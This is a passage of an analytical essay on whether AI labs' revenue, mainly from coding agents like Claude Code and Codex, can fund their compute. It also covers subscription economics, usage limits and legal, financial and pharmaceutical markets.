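The labs' prices are a more independent sign of demand. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models at higher API prices and took steps to make large customers pay those prices. Willison concludes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that coding agents and similar agents for office work had finally given the labs a product that people would pay well for. In February, only about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users were paying consumer subscribers.

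### Coding's share of lab revenue

Neither lab has published a figure for coding as a whole. Anthropic receives 54% of what businesses spend on AI for coding, according to a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. People might mistake this for coding's share of Anthropic's revenue. AllMind notes that Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic.

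Based on the two figures in VentureBeat, Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code together brought in about $1.6 billion, or 32% to 40% of Anthropic's run rate in mid-2025. Coding's true share was higher, because other developers were also using Claude through the API to write code.

Coding made up about 44% of Anthropic's API traffic and 36% of use on its chatbot site, Claude.ai, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Traffic is an imperfect guide to revenue, since a long coding task can cost far more than a short reply to a customer.

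Around half seems a reasonable rough guess for coding's share of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026. Claude Code accounts for 28%. If 44% of the remaining revenue also came from coding, the total would be about 60%, and if none did, it would be 28%. The guess combines an unsourced revenue figure with older usage data. It also counts all Claude Code revenue as coding revenue, although people use the tool for other work too.

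Coding probably made up a much smaller share of OpenAI's revenue, at least at first. The Information reported that virtually all of the company's revenue in mid-2025 came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Codex must have raised coding's share since then, but the public figures don't show by how much. Programming therefore explains Anthropic's growth well, but only partly explains OpenAI's.

### What employers get for their money

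High spending doesn't prove that coding tools save employers money. Controlled experiments are better evidence, and their results are mixed.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers with access to GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained the most. The experiments tested an early version of Copilot that suggested the next lines of code, so they provide little evidence about agents.

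METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result with experts. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues asked 16 developers to do 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

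That trial was small, and its tools were older than most that developers now pay for. But the developers' mistake matters for the narrow-revenue argument. It suggests that employers could spend a lot on AI because their staff feel faster, then cut back when they measure the results.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

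The second trial probably underestimated the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these may have been the tasks where it helps most, so METR decided to change the design of its experiments.

More recent data from Anthropic shows that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. Anthropic estimated that value by comparing the tasks with freelance job postings, so the rise shows that people were giving Claude Code more valuable work but doesn't measure how much time they saved.

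An employer needs only a fairly small productivity gain to recover the cost of the tool. The heaviest 5% of Claude Code users cost up to about $1,500 a month each. If a developer costs $15,000 a month in pay and other expenses, a 10% productivity gain would cover that cost, provided the extra work is worth having. The improvement in the Copilot experiments and the 18% in METR's second trial would be enough, but the 4% would not. Most users cost less, so they need a smaller gain.

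Some companies are not satisfied. Axios reports that in a Bain consulting survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey covered all kinds of AI, and a saving of less than 10% could still be far more than the AI cost. But 赵 reports that Taylor also told OpenAI's staff that heavy users of Claude Code end up with large bills and look for alternatives. Taylor was hoping to win those customers for Codex, and if they switch to it, their money will still go to a frontier lab.

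### Is coding already broad adoption?

Critics of the narrow-revenue argument could object that software is a broad market, because banks, shops and hospitals depend on it and ultimately pay the programmers who use Claude Code. On this view, coding revenue is a sign that AI has already spread through the economy.

Software companies buy AI because their own customers want software, so the labs' coding revenue depends on demand for software. In a deep recession, banks and shops would buy less software, and software companies would probably spend less on coding agents.

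But the dependence claim is about how long organisations take to adopt AI, and a software company's customers don't have to adopt AI themselves. A hospital might buy a scheduling system from a company whose programmers use Claude Code. The hospital doesn't have to retrain its nurses to work with AI or let a model make medical decisions, and may not know that AI wrote some of the code. Its money reaches Anthropic through a purchase it might have made anyway. The labs need broad demand for software, which already exists, and can earn coding revenue long before AI changes how hospitals work.

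The objection is stronger when people outside software use coding agents themselves. By June 2026, about 20% of Codex users were not developers, according to 虎嗅网. OpenAI says use by non-developers has grown 137-fold, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that all of this data comes from OpenAI. The 137-fold figure also means little without the starting number. Anthropic reports a similar shift in Claude Code, with more people using it to analyse data and write ordinary documents.

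If accountants and marketing staff become a large part of the market, coding agents will no longer be a narrow source of revenue. That would weaken the first premise of the narrow-revenue argument. It would also weaken the dependence claim, because AI would be spreading to other occupations within a few years instead of decades. For now, four in five Codex users are developers, and the best-documented revenue comes from tools made for them.

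## Heavy users and flat-rate subscriptions

The narrow-revenue argument relies partly on a small share of heavy users, so it matters how they pay. A programmer who runs coding agents all day can be one of a lab's best customers if their employer pays by the token, because every extra task brings in money. On a flat-rate subscription, the same programmer can be one of its worst, since each extra task uses compute without adding revenue.

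### Why flat rates suit software better than AI

Most internet services can charge everyone the same monthly fee because a heavy user costs them little more than a light one. Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute supply, gives Google Workspace as an example in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. He says that with AI, someone who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much.

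A flat-rate AI plan therefore makes money only if light users subsidise heavy ones. But before people buy a plan, they have some idea of how much they will use it, so a $200 plan attracts those who expect to get more than $200 of use out of it and puts off those who expect less. Once subscribers have paid, further requests are free to them, so they have no reason to skip a task that is barely worth doing.

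People can only use a chatbot as fast as they can think of questions, type them and read the answers. A coding agent can work for hours unattended, even overnight, and a programmer can run several at once.

### When does a flat plan lose money?

Suppose 100 people each pay $200 a month, so the lab takes in $20,000. Most of them use $60 of compute a month, and a few use $2,000. If all 100 were light users, compute would cost $6,000 and the lab would have $14,000 left. Each heavy user who replaces a light one adds $1,940 to the cost. The plan breaks even when the share of heavy users is

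(200 − 60) / (2,000 − 60) = 7.2%

The lab keeps $420 with seven heavy users but loses $1,520 with eight. Seven heavy users account for over 70% of the compute, although they pay only 7% of the fees.

The plan can also start losing money if light users cancel, even if the number of heavy users stays the same. Suppose it has five heavy users, which leaves the lab with $4,300 a month. Then 40 light users cancel because $200 is too much for what they do. The remaining 60 subscribers pay $12,000 and use $13,300 of compute. The lab could cover this by raising the price to about $222, but that would drive away more light users.

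A usage limit works better. If the lab caps each user at $800 of compute a month, the plan can have 18 heavy users in every 100 before it loses money. If the limit is $200, the plan can't lose money on compute at all, but it is then effectively a prepaid bundle of tokens.

### What heavy subscribers really cost

The $2,000 in this example comes from Cursor, which competes with Claude Code. In an internal analysis, Cursor estimated that a subscriber on Anthropic's $200 plan could use up to that much compute a month in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, which cites Forbes. A person who had seen later analyses put the figure at about $5,000 in 2026. At that level, three heavy users in 100 would make the plan lose money.

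These figures may be API prices, which Cursor itself would pay, rather than Anthropic's costs. According to the website AI Productivity, $5,000 of tokens at API prices costs Anthropic only about $500, so it loses $300 a month on an extreme subscriber instead of $4,800. If each heavy user cost $500, the plan in the example could cover its costs even if almost one in three subscribers were heavy users. But the tenfold gap between price and cost is the site's assumption and does not come from Anthropic's accounts.

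Willison measured his own use in May 2026, when he was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each. Over 30 days, he used tokens worth about $1,200 at API prices in Claude Code and $980 in Codex. He calls himself a moderately heavy user who doesn't run agents around the clock. Even if serving his tokens cost Anthropic only a tenth of the API price, it would have spent about $120 on his $100 subscription. At half the API price, it would have spent about $600.

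### From unlimited access to weekly limits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its new $200-per-month plan, because people used it much more than expected. *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman had chosen the price himself and thought it would make money. The plan gave subscribers unlimited access to o1, then OpenAI's latest model, and access to a video generator. Altman gave no figures. OpenAI had not yet released Codex, so the plan was losing money even before coding agents increased usage.

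Cursor had similar trouble a few months later. It had been cutting subscribers off after 500 requests, and when it changed this limit in mid-2025, many ran up large bills without realising. It offered refunds for unexpected use between June 16 and July 4. Willison took this as a sign that investors might soon stop subsidising tokens.

On July 28, 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Pro and Max subscriptions, in addition to the existing limits that reset every five hours. The announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), estimated that the new limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. Anthropic blamed people who ran Claude Code continuously, shared accounts or resold access. One user on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of Claude Code. If that means at least $20,000 in a month, this person used at least as much as all 100 subscribers in the example pay.

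The limits were still generous. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, and 24 to 40 hours with the more expensive Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so subscribers could use up the Sonnet allowance only by running more than one agent at once. People who reached a limit could buy more usage at API prices.

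### The shortage of 2026

In 2026, the labs limited usage both because they were short of compute and because some subscribers were unprofitable. In late March, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, Scientific American reports. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak times, which were 8am to 2pm Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. Anthropic also stopped OpenClaw and some other outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions.

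OpenAI also rationed compute. It set daily limits for subscribers to its $20 Plus plan to prevent very long sessions, and closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free up capacity. But when Anthropic restricted peak-time use, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

Heavy subscribers cost a lab more when chips are scarce, because their requests take compute that the lab could have sold at API prices or used for research. When the lab has spare chips, an extra request costs little more than electricity. Heim mentions reports that around 60% of compute was going to research and development, and describes a constant trade-off between building better models and serving users. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic states twice in its prospectus that customers want more compute than it has, but does not explain how it allocates its supply.

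In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, which it said would let it raise usage limits. It raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from May 13 to August 19, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Saini (2026) reports in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that a permanent 25% increase was due to follow on September 14. For a subscriber who uses the whole allowance, a 25% increase at the same monthly price makes each token 20% cheaper.

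At the end of October, OpenAI doubled usage limits on its $100, $200 and $500 plans for Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). At almost the same time, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, now called Ultra, but kept the weekly one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026) notes that Ultra's weekly allowance is ten times that of the $20 Pro plan. Ultra subscribers therefore get no more weekly use per dollar than Pro subscribers, but they are more likely to use all of it, so Ultra probably still uses more compute per dollar of revenue.

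### Billing by use

The labs have moved further toward usage-based pricing for companies than for individuals. In August 2025, Anthropic advertised Enterprise seats that included "enough usage for a typical workday". It later switched to charging $20 per seat plus API prices for all usage. Willison notes that an Anthropic spokesperson dated this change to November 2025, though existing customers found out only as they renewed their contracts. In January 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman had said OpenAI might consider usage-based pricing. OpenAI moved Codex to token-based pricing in April 2026, including for existing enterprise customers.

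Anthropic's revenue figures do not yet show subscriptions disappearing, though an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects them to. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from consumption (customers who pay by use) and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra. In the table below, the figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from 华尔街见闻, and the third-quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus the half-year totals.

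| Period | Consumption | Subscriptions | Subscriptions' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $13.2 billion | about $3.7 billion | about 22% |
| First nine months of 2026 | $26.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 21% |

Subscriptions have grown slightly faster than consumption, even though Anthropic moved its enterprise customers to usage-based billing. Part of the subscription revenue comes from companies' fees for Team and Enterprise seats, so individuals supplied less than 21% of the total. Anthropic does not publish their share.

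Subscribers supplied 21% of the revenue but may have used much more than 21% of the compute that went to paying customers. If they used three times as many tokens as their fees would buy at API prices, they would have used $20.7 billion worth in nine months, compared with $26.3 billion for consumption customers. That would be 44% of the tokens. The threefold figure is only an illustration. Willison's figure for Claude Code was twelvefold, but many subscribers hardly use their plans.

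### How much the heaviest users spend

华尔街见闻 explains in its article on Anthropic's prospectus that the top 5% of Claude Code users on Enterprise plans spend about 20 times as much as Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code, who cost less than $75 a month on average. The figure is widely repeated as a comparison between enterprise accounts, but it is about individual users, not companies. The summary above the same article leaves out the "top 5%", which makes it seem that every Claude Code user spends 20 times as much.

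Most of them spend far less. Anthropic's documentation puts the average cost of Claude Code at about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month. It also says 90% of users stay below $30 a day (Rojas, 2026, *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*). Before April 2026, Anthropic had put the average at about $6 a day. It said it had not changed its prices and had only updated the figure to reflect real usage.

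The top 5% of users may supply roughly 30% to 50% of what companies spend on Claude Code. If each of them spends $1,500 a month, they add $75 to the average across all users, which is 30% of a $250 average or 50% of a $150 average. The true share may be lower, because $1,500 is the most that the "20 times" comparison allows. The figures for the average and the top group also come from different data, which may not cover the same users or months.

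Heavy users probably have large bills more because they run many agents than because they work longer hours. Rojas reports that a team of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session, because each agent keeps its own copy of the task's history. Work that usually costs a developer $13 a day would cost about $90 with such a team.

### Can a small share of users carry a lab?

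A million heavy users paying $1,500 a month by the token would bring in $18 billion a year, as much as 75 million Pro subscribers. It would take about 3 million of them to match Anthropic's consumption revenue in the third quarter. Much of that revenue comes from companies that build Claude into products, such as customer service bots that can send requests all day, rather than from individual users.

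On flat-rate plans, the same people could cost the lab more than they pay. At API prices, Willison would have paid Anthropic $1,200 for his month of Claude Code instead of $100. If the tokens cost Anthropic $600, half the API price, billing by use would have left it with $600 for research and other expenses, while the subscription lost it $500. He might have run fewer tasks if he had paid for each one, so Anthropic did not necessarily miss out on the full $1,100 difference. But it would still have saved the compute for the tasks he skipped.

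A lab might accept such losses as marketing. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic says in its prospectus that Claude has spread largely through developers who start using it and then persuade their employers to adopt it. Suppose a heavy subscriber costs Anthropic $300 a month more than they pay, or $3,600 a year. If they persuade a team of ten to pay $200 a month each, that brings in $24,000 a year. After spending half of that on compute, Anthropic would have $12,000 left, so three such teams would cover a year's losses on ten heavy subscribers. Anthropic also warns that the strategy assumes individual adoption will keep leading to adoption by organisations.

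A small share of users can therefore cover much of a lab's costs if they pay by use, or if their subscriptions eventually lead to customers who do. But most of the best-documented heavy users are programmers whose employers pay the bill, so adding their spending to that of software developers and large enterprises would count some of the same money more than once. Their spending also depends on employers continuing to approve it, and billing by use makes the cost easy to see. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month.

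## Law, finance and drug discovery

The narrow-revenue argument would be stronger if the labs had a second market like programming. Law, finance and drug discovery seem good candidates because their work is expensive, but the labs don't necessarily earn more from a task just because a highly paid person used to do it. A partner at a top law firm may bill $1,000 an hour, ten times the cost of the developer in the refund example, and the labs could still earn no more from the partner's task than from the developer's.

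### Value, willingness to pay and value capture

The value a tool creates is its total benefit to everyone it affects, such as the hours of work it saves. Willingness to pay is the most a particular buyer would spend rather than go without the tool. It can be far below the value created if someone else gets most of the benefit. Value capture is the part of the value a seller turns into revenue. A lab may capture very little because rivals offer similar models and other companies stand between it and the user.

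Spellbook makes contract software for lawyers. In Anthropic's case study *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*, Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, says that an agreement that used to take a lawyer about 10 hours now takes about one. At $1,000 an hour, that cuts the cost of the lawyer's time from $10,000 to $1,000. This is close to a best case, because the figures come from marketing material and a partner charging that rate would normally leave much of the work to cheaper colleagues.

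Suppose the lawyer uses Harvey, the best-known legal AI product, and handles 20 such contracts a month. Asplund's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* puts Harvey's price at about $1,200 a month per user, so the software costs $60 per contract. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which tests models on long legal tasks, gives a rough guide to the cost of the model. Claude Opus 5.5 used about $22 of tokens on each task. If Harvey bought those tokens through a cloud company that kept 16%, Anthropic would receive about $18.50.

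| | Amount per contract | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's time saved | $9,000 | 100% |
| Harvey's fee | $60 | 0.7% |
| Tokens, which Harvey pays for out of its fee | $22 | 0.24% |
| Anthropic's revenue after the cloud's cut | $18.50 | 0.2% |

Consultants may also take a share of clients' AI spending, since whatever a client spends on installation leaves less for software. Sacra reports that PwC, for example, packages Claude into its work for clients.

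If Anthropic charged several times as much, the tool would still be a bargain, but Harvey could switch to another model. In the Vals AI test, a model called Muse Ember did slightly better than all but one of its rivals and cost 12 cents per task. At that price, the lab would receive about $1 for every $75,000 of lawyers' time saved.

Even so, $18.50 per contract comes to $370 a month per lawyer, which is more than companies spend on the average Claude Code user. Labs could therefore earn as much per lawyer as they do per programmer, if lawyers used AI this heavily.

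### What lawyers pay now

Sacra's *Legora* estimates that Legora, Harvey's main rival, had 130,000 lawyers using its product each month in September 2026 and more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. That is about $130 a month per lawyer, and only part of it goes to the AI labs.

| | Harvey | Legora |
|---|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue, end of 2025 | $195 million | about $50 million |
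| Annual recurring revenue, September 2026 | over $400 million | over $200 million |
| Customers, September 2026 | over 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Revenue per customer | about $130,000 | about $95,000 |
| Early price per user per month | about $1,200 | about $250 |

Harvey's September figures come from its co-founder Winston Weinberg, as reported by the legal journalist Robert Ambrogi (2026), and its 2025 figures come from Asplund. Both companies have been discounting heavily, and some law firms buy a few licences from each and move them between lawyers as cases come and go, so list prices overstate what many customers pay.

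Harvey's token use has grown much faster than its revenue. Weinberg said in Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens* that Harvey processed about 1 trillion tokens in January 2026 and was on course for 12 or 13 trillion in the month it passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue. Its revenue per million tokens therefore fell from about $16 to about $2. Anthropic's mid-priced model, Sonnet 5.5, lists at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, Harvey can cover its costs only if many of its tokens are repeated text, which is cheaper, or go to cheaper models.

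Harvey has also begun training its own model, Tenet, on top of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Harvey reports that, in separate experiments with other open-weight models, it cut the cost of extracting data from large document sets to about a tenth of that of the strongest alternatives, and the cost of searching a firm's past work by 90%. Harvey still has to bring most of these research results into its product. If it does, the frontier labs will receive no revenue from a larger share of the tokens Harvey uses.

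In Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Has A Growing Token Price Problem* (2026), the legal AI expert Antti Innanen describes most legal AI companies as middlemen who buy tokens and resell them at a premium. Some want to charge for results instead. Jake Jones, a co-founder of the legal AI company Flank, told Artificial Lawyer that Flank now bases its prices on the human work its system replaces. This could help Flank capture more of the value, but the lab that supplies its model would still be paid by the token and wouldn't share in that gain unless it raised its prices.

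### Hourly billing and liability

About 90% of legal revenue comes from hourly billing, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. In the contract example, a law firm that bills by the hour would charge $1,000 instead of $10,000. The client would get the whole $9,000 saving, and the firm would lose that much revenue unless it found other work for its lawyer. If it couldn't, it might not be willing to pay anything for the tool.

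Many law firms can currently fill the time AI saves with other work. Average law firm profits grew 13% in 2025, during the strongest growth in demand since the 2008 financial crisis, and most lawyers expect AI to let them do more work rather than replace them. But legal spending on AI is more sensitive to a downturn than it looks, because if demand fell, a lawyer who saved nine hours with an AI tool could have no other work to bill for in that time.

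A company's own legal department doesn't have this problem, because its lawyers are on salary and it benefits when they finish sooner. Legal departments supplied 42% of Harvey's revenue by the time that revenue reached $300 million, and were a faster-growing customer group than law firms. Spellbook also says they are its fastest adopters. But their savings are smaller. If an in-house lawyer costs $150 an hour, saving nine hours is worth $1,350.

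Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) reports that clients have started asking law firms for lower bills because of AI, while the firms' AI costs are rising. Legora has announced pricing that takes token use into account, and Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, thinks law firms may increasingly pass token costs on to clients. A client who sees those costs on a bill has more reason to ask whether a cheaper model would do.

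Liability makes lawyers cautious about using AI, but it gives those who do use it good reason to pay for the most reliable model. Courts have fined lawyers for filings full of invented case citations (James, 2026, *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles*). Spellbook switched its contract reviews from Sonnet 4.6 to the more expensive Opus 4.6 after customers complained that they had to run a review three or four times to find everything.

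The best public evidence on reliability is Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. An agent receives a folder of documents and must produce finished legal work, which passes only if it meets every criterion experts have set. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in May 2026, 7.1%, at a cost of about $51 per task. In November, Gemini 4 Argon passed 27% of tasks in the Vals AI version, at about $11 per task. Vals AI and Harvey had fixed some problems with the test by then, which may explain part of the improvement.

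Gemini 4 Argon met 96% of the individual criteria. Tasks of this kind have about 50 criteria on average, so this score still means about two mistakes per task. A lawyer who doesn't know where the mistakes are has to check everything, which limits the time saved. The benchmark also has no human comparison group, and language models do the grading, so it is weaker evidence about productivity than the randomised trials of coding tools.

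Contrary Research estimates that early 2026 models could handle roughly 80% of legal tasks, while only 15% of lawyers used AI in their daily work. The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the benchmark results unless it includes work that a lawyer still has to correct. The 15% figure is easier to believe because most firms gain little from finishing early.

### Finance

Financial work has more in common with programming. An analyst might ask an agent to collect a company's results, update a spreadsheet that estimates its value and prepare a presentation for investors. A program can check that a balance sheet balances or that a figure matches the published accounts, but not whether the company is a good investment, which may take years to become clear.

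The labs sell to financial firms mostly through their ordinary business plans, such as Claude Enterprise, which bills by use and connects to spreadsheets and financial data services. Harvey's fastest-growing customer group is in financial services, but these customers buy it largely for legal and compliance work.

A bank or insurer has to be able to explain its numbers to auditors and regulators. It may need to record which documents an agent used, have someone check the result and show that the agent gives consistent answers. These costs reduce what it is willing to pay:

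W = S − K − pL

Here W is the most the bank would pay for one task, S is the value of the time saved, K is the cost of checking and record-keeping, p is the chance that a serious mistake gets through, and L is what that mistake would cost. Suppose an agent saves an analyst four hours at $100 an hour, checking costs $100 and a mistake would cost $200,000. If a serious mistake gets through in one of every 1,000 tasks, the expected loss is $200 per task and the bank would pay up to $100. If mistakes get through twice as often, the expected loss rises to $400 and the bank would lose $100 per task even if the agent were free.

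A small improvement in reliability can therefore open up a large market, while a cut in token prices may barely expand it. For the same reason, companies might begin with internal research, where mistakes do little harm, and wait before letting an agent approve loans.

There is little evidence of savings. Sacra reports that PwC helped shorten an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. That measures how long the customer waited, not how many hours people worked. If an application used to spend most of those 10 weeks in a queue, the insurer may have saved little in wages. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of redesigning the process.

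Revenue was rising at Rogo and Hebbia, which make AI tools for financial firms, according to the headline of The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms*. Banks may well spend more on the labs' models than law firms do, since banks are larger and employ many programmers. But much of that spending would be on coding, which is already included in the narrow-revenue argument.

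### Drug discovery

A successful drug can earn billions of dollars a year, but a lab that charges by the token would receive hardly any of the value its AI system created by helping to find one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens, and had helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. Even if all those tokens were billed at Claude Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million, a customer would have paid $10,500 for the search.

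Drug companies typically pay smaller research firms a fee at the start, milestone payments when a drug candidate reaches certain stages, and royalties, a percentage of sales if the drug reaches the market. An AI lab could try to negotiate the same terms, but it would have to wait for the later payments and accept that most candidates fail.

Suppose a drug company promises a lab $100 million when regulators approve a drug, plus 5% of sales. Trials and review take eight years, and one candidate in ten succeeds. The expected approval payment is $10 million. If investors require a 10% annual return, its value today is

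$10 million / 1.10⁸ = $4.7 million

The drug has a one in ten chance of succeeding. If it succeeds and sells $1 billion a year, the lab earns $50 million a year in royalties.

That is far more than $10,500, but almost none of it would arrive in time to pay for the next few models. Jack Clark forecasts that AI systems may be improving themselves by 2028, six years before a drug candidate entering trials in 2026 would bring in its first approval payment. Faster discovery doesn't remove this delay, because doctors still have to give the drug to patients and wait for the results. A lab could sell its future royalties to investors at a discount for the risk. It could also negotiate payments for earlier milestones, such as the start of human trials, but these are usually much smaller.

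Anthropic has an internal life sciences laboratory and is testing a product that connects Claude to scientific databases. Sacra says Anthropic has not disclosed any commercially significant revenue from scientific research. Pharmaceutical companies are Harvey's second-fastest-growing group of customers, but Harvey sells them help with legal work, so their growth is not evidence that AI companies are making money from drug discovery.

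### When a lab enters its customers' market

Because the labs capture so little of the value when other companies resell their models, they have an incentive to sell directly to lawyers and bankers. Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in May 2026. A month later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) warned that Anthropic's industry products threatened companies that build on its models. OpenAI followed with a legal offering in September. Microsoft launched its own in October, becoming the fourth AI giant to do so in five months, according to Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026). Weinberg told Sourcery that he considers the labs Harvey's main competitor, ahead of other legal software companies.

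Spellbook used mostly Claude models in its product, with about 15 Claude agent set-ups for contract review alone, and its engineers worked with Claude Code. But according to Sacra, Forbes reported in November 2026 that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered the contract-review market.

Spellbook could switch because it had never trained a model of its own. It had tried adapting one early on but gave up. Stevenson says most of the value his company adds is in the software around the models, such as tools that preserve formatting in Word documents. Spellbook also tracks how many of its suggestions lawyers accept, so it can tell fairly quickly whether a new model is good enough.

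The loss to Anthropic was small. Even if each of Spellbook's 530,000 monthly reviews used $20 of tokens, probably an overestimate, Spellbook would have been paying about $127 million a year, or 0.16% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue. Anthropic might reasonably accept that loss. Suppose lawyers spend $100 million on legal AI products, and the companies selling them pay Anthropic $25 million for tokens. If all of those companies leave, Anthropic can replace the lost revenue by winning a quarter of the lawyers' spending, though it would also have to pay for sales staff and customer support. Anthropic had taken a similar risk with Claude Code, which competes with Cursor.

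Spellbook did not escape the conflict by moving to OpenAI, which also sells to law firms directly. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presents its legal offering as a foundation on which law firms and legal software companies, including Harvey and Legora, can build. That is better for application firms than a rival contract-review tool would be.

Spellbook's spending at least stayed with a frontier lab, but an application firm that trains an open-weight model instead, as Harvey is doing, takes its spending away from the labs altogether. The labs give more of their customers a reason to do this by competing with them.

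### New professions and diffusion

Law is the only one of the three fields with well-documented AI revenue, and that revenue is still too small to matter much to the labs. If Harvey and Legora paid Anthropic all of their combined $600 million a year, they would supply less than 1% of its run-rate revenue, while coding probably supplies about half. Lawyers' direct purchases from the labs would add to the legal total, but the published figures don't show how much. Drug discovery pays very little. Finance may already pay more than law, but its spending is harder to separate from spending on coding.

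Adding more professions could also undermine the argument, because at some point a list of narrow markets becomes the whole economy. The number of professions is a poor guide to when that happens. A better one is whether the paying customers have had to reorganise their work, because the dependence claim rests on that reorganisation being slow.

By this measure, most legal revenue is still narrow. Spellbook works inside Microsoft Word, so lawyers can keep their documents and habits. Harvey sells to 80% of the 100 largest law firms, but only a small minority of lawyers use AI every day. This suggests that firms can buy licences long before they change how they work.

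Earning much more from lawyers would require greater change, of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor call diffusion. At $370 a month per lawyer, the labs would need about 2.3 million lawyers, more than there are in the United States, to earn $10 billion a year. Each lawyer would have to put 20 long contracts a month through an agent. Law firms could hardly keep billing for the hours this work used to take, and they would need new ways to train junior lawyers and check their work.

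AI use might also spread beyond law. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue in an essay series for Harvard Law School that law is a "gateway drug" for AI because it connects to every other part of a business. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, applies this idea to Harvey. Harvey's growth among banks and drug companies fits the idea so far, although it has mostly reached their legal departments.

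These changes don't have to take decades. Legora's revenue quadrupled in about nine months, and in-house teams don't have to wait for law firms to give up hourly billing. But law will become a market the size of coding only if lawyers change how they work, and the labs would then be relying on the kind of adoption that, according to the narrow-revenue argument, they don't need.

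## Whether present revenue covers the cost of compute

Lawyers and drug companies add little to the labs' revenue so far, so programmers and other business users have to cover most of the costs. The second premise of the narrow-revenue argument is that they can do so with help from ordinary financing. The evidence for this premise differs sharply between Anthropic, which roughly breaks even, and OpenAI, which spends about twice what it earns.

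### Where a lab's money goes

A lab can spend on research and training whatever it has left after its other costs, plus any new money it raises:

T = R − S − O + F

T is the budget for research and training, and R is revenue. S is the cost of serving customers, which is mainly inference, and O is all other costs, including staff and marketing. F is new money from investors and lenders. A lab that earns $10 billion, spends $2 billion on inference and $3 billion on other costs, and raises $4 billion can spend $9 billion on research and training. Without the new money, it could spend $5 billion.

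A lab can therefore make a loss even though its customers pay for much of its research. If R is greater than S + O, it can end its losses by doing less research, unless it has already signed contracts for the compute.

Anthropic's revenue far exceeds the cost of serving its customers. Kahn reports that this cost was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, treats the resulting 85% margin as a problem for people who doubt the business. The margin also suggests that a heavy subscriber's tokens cost Anthropic closer to a tenth of the API price than to half.

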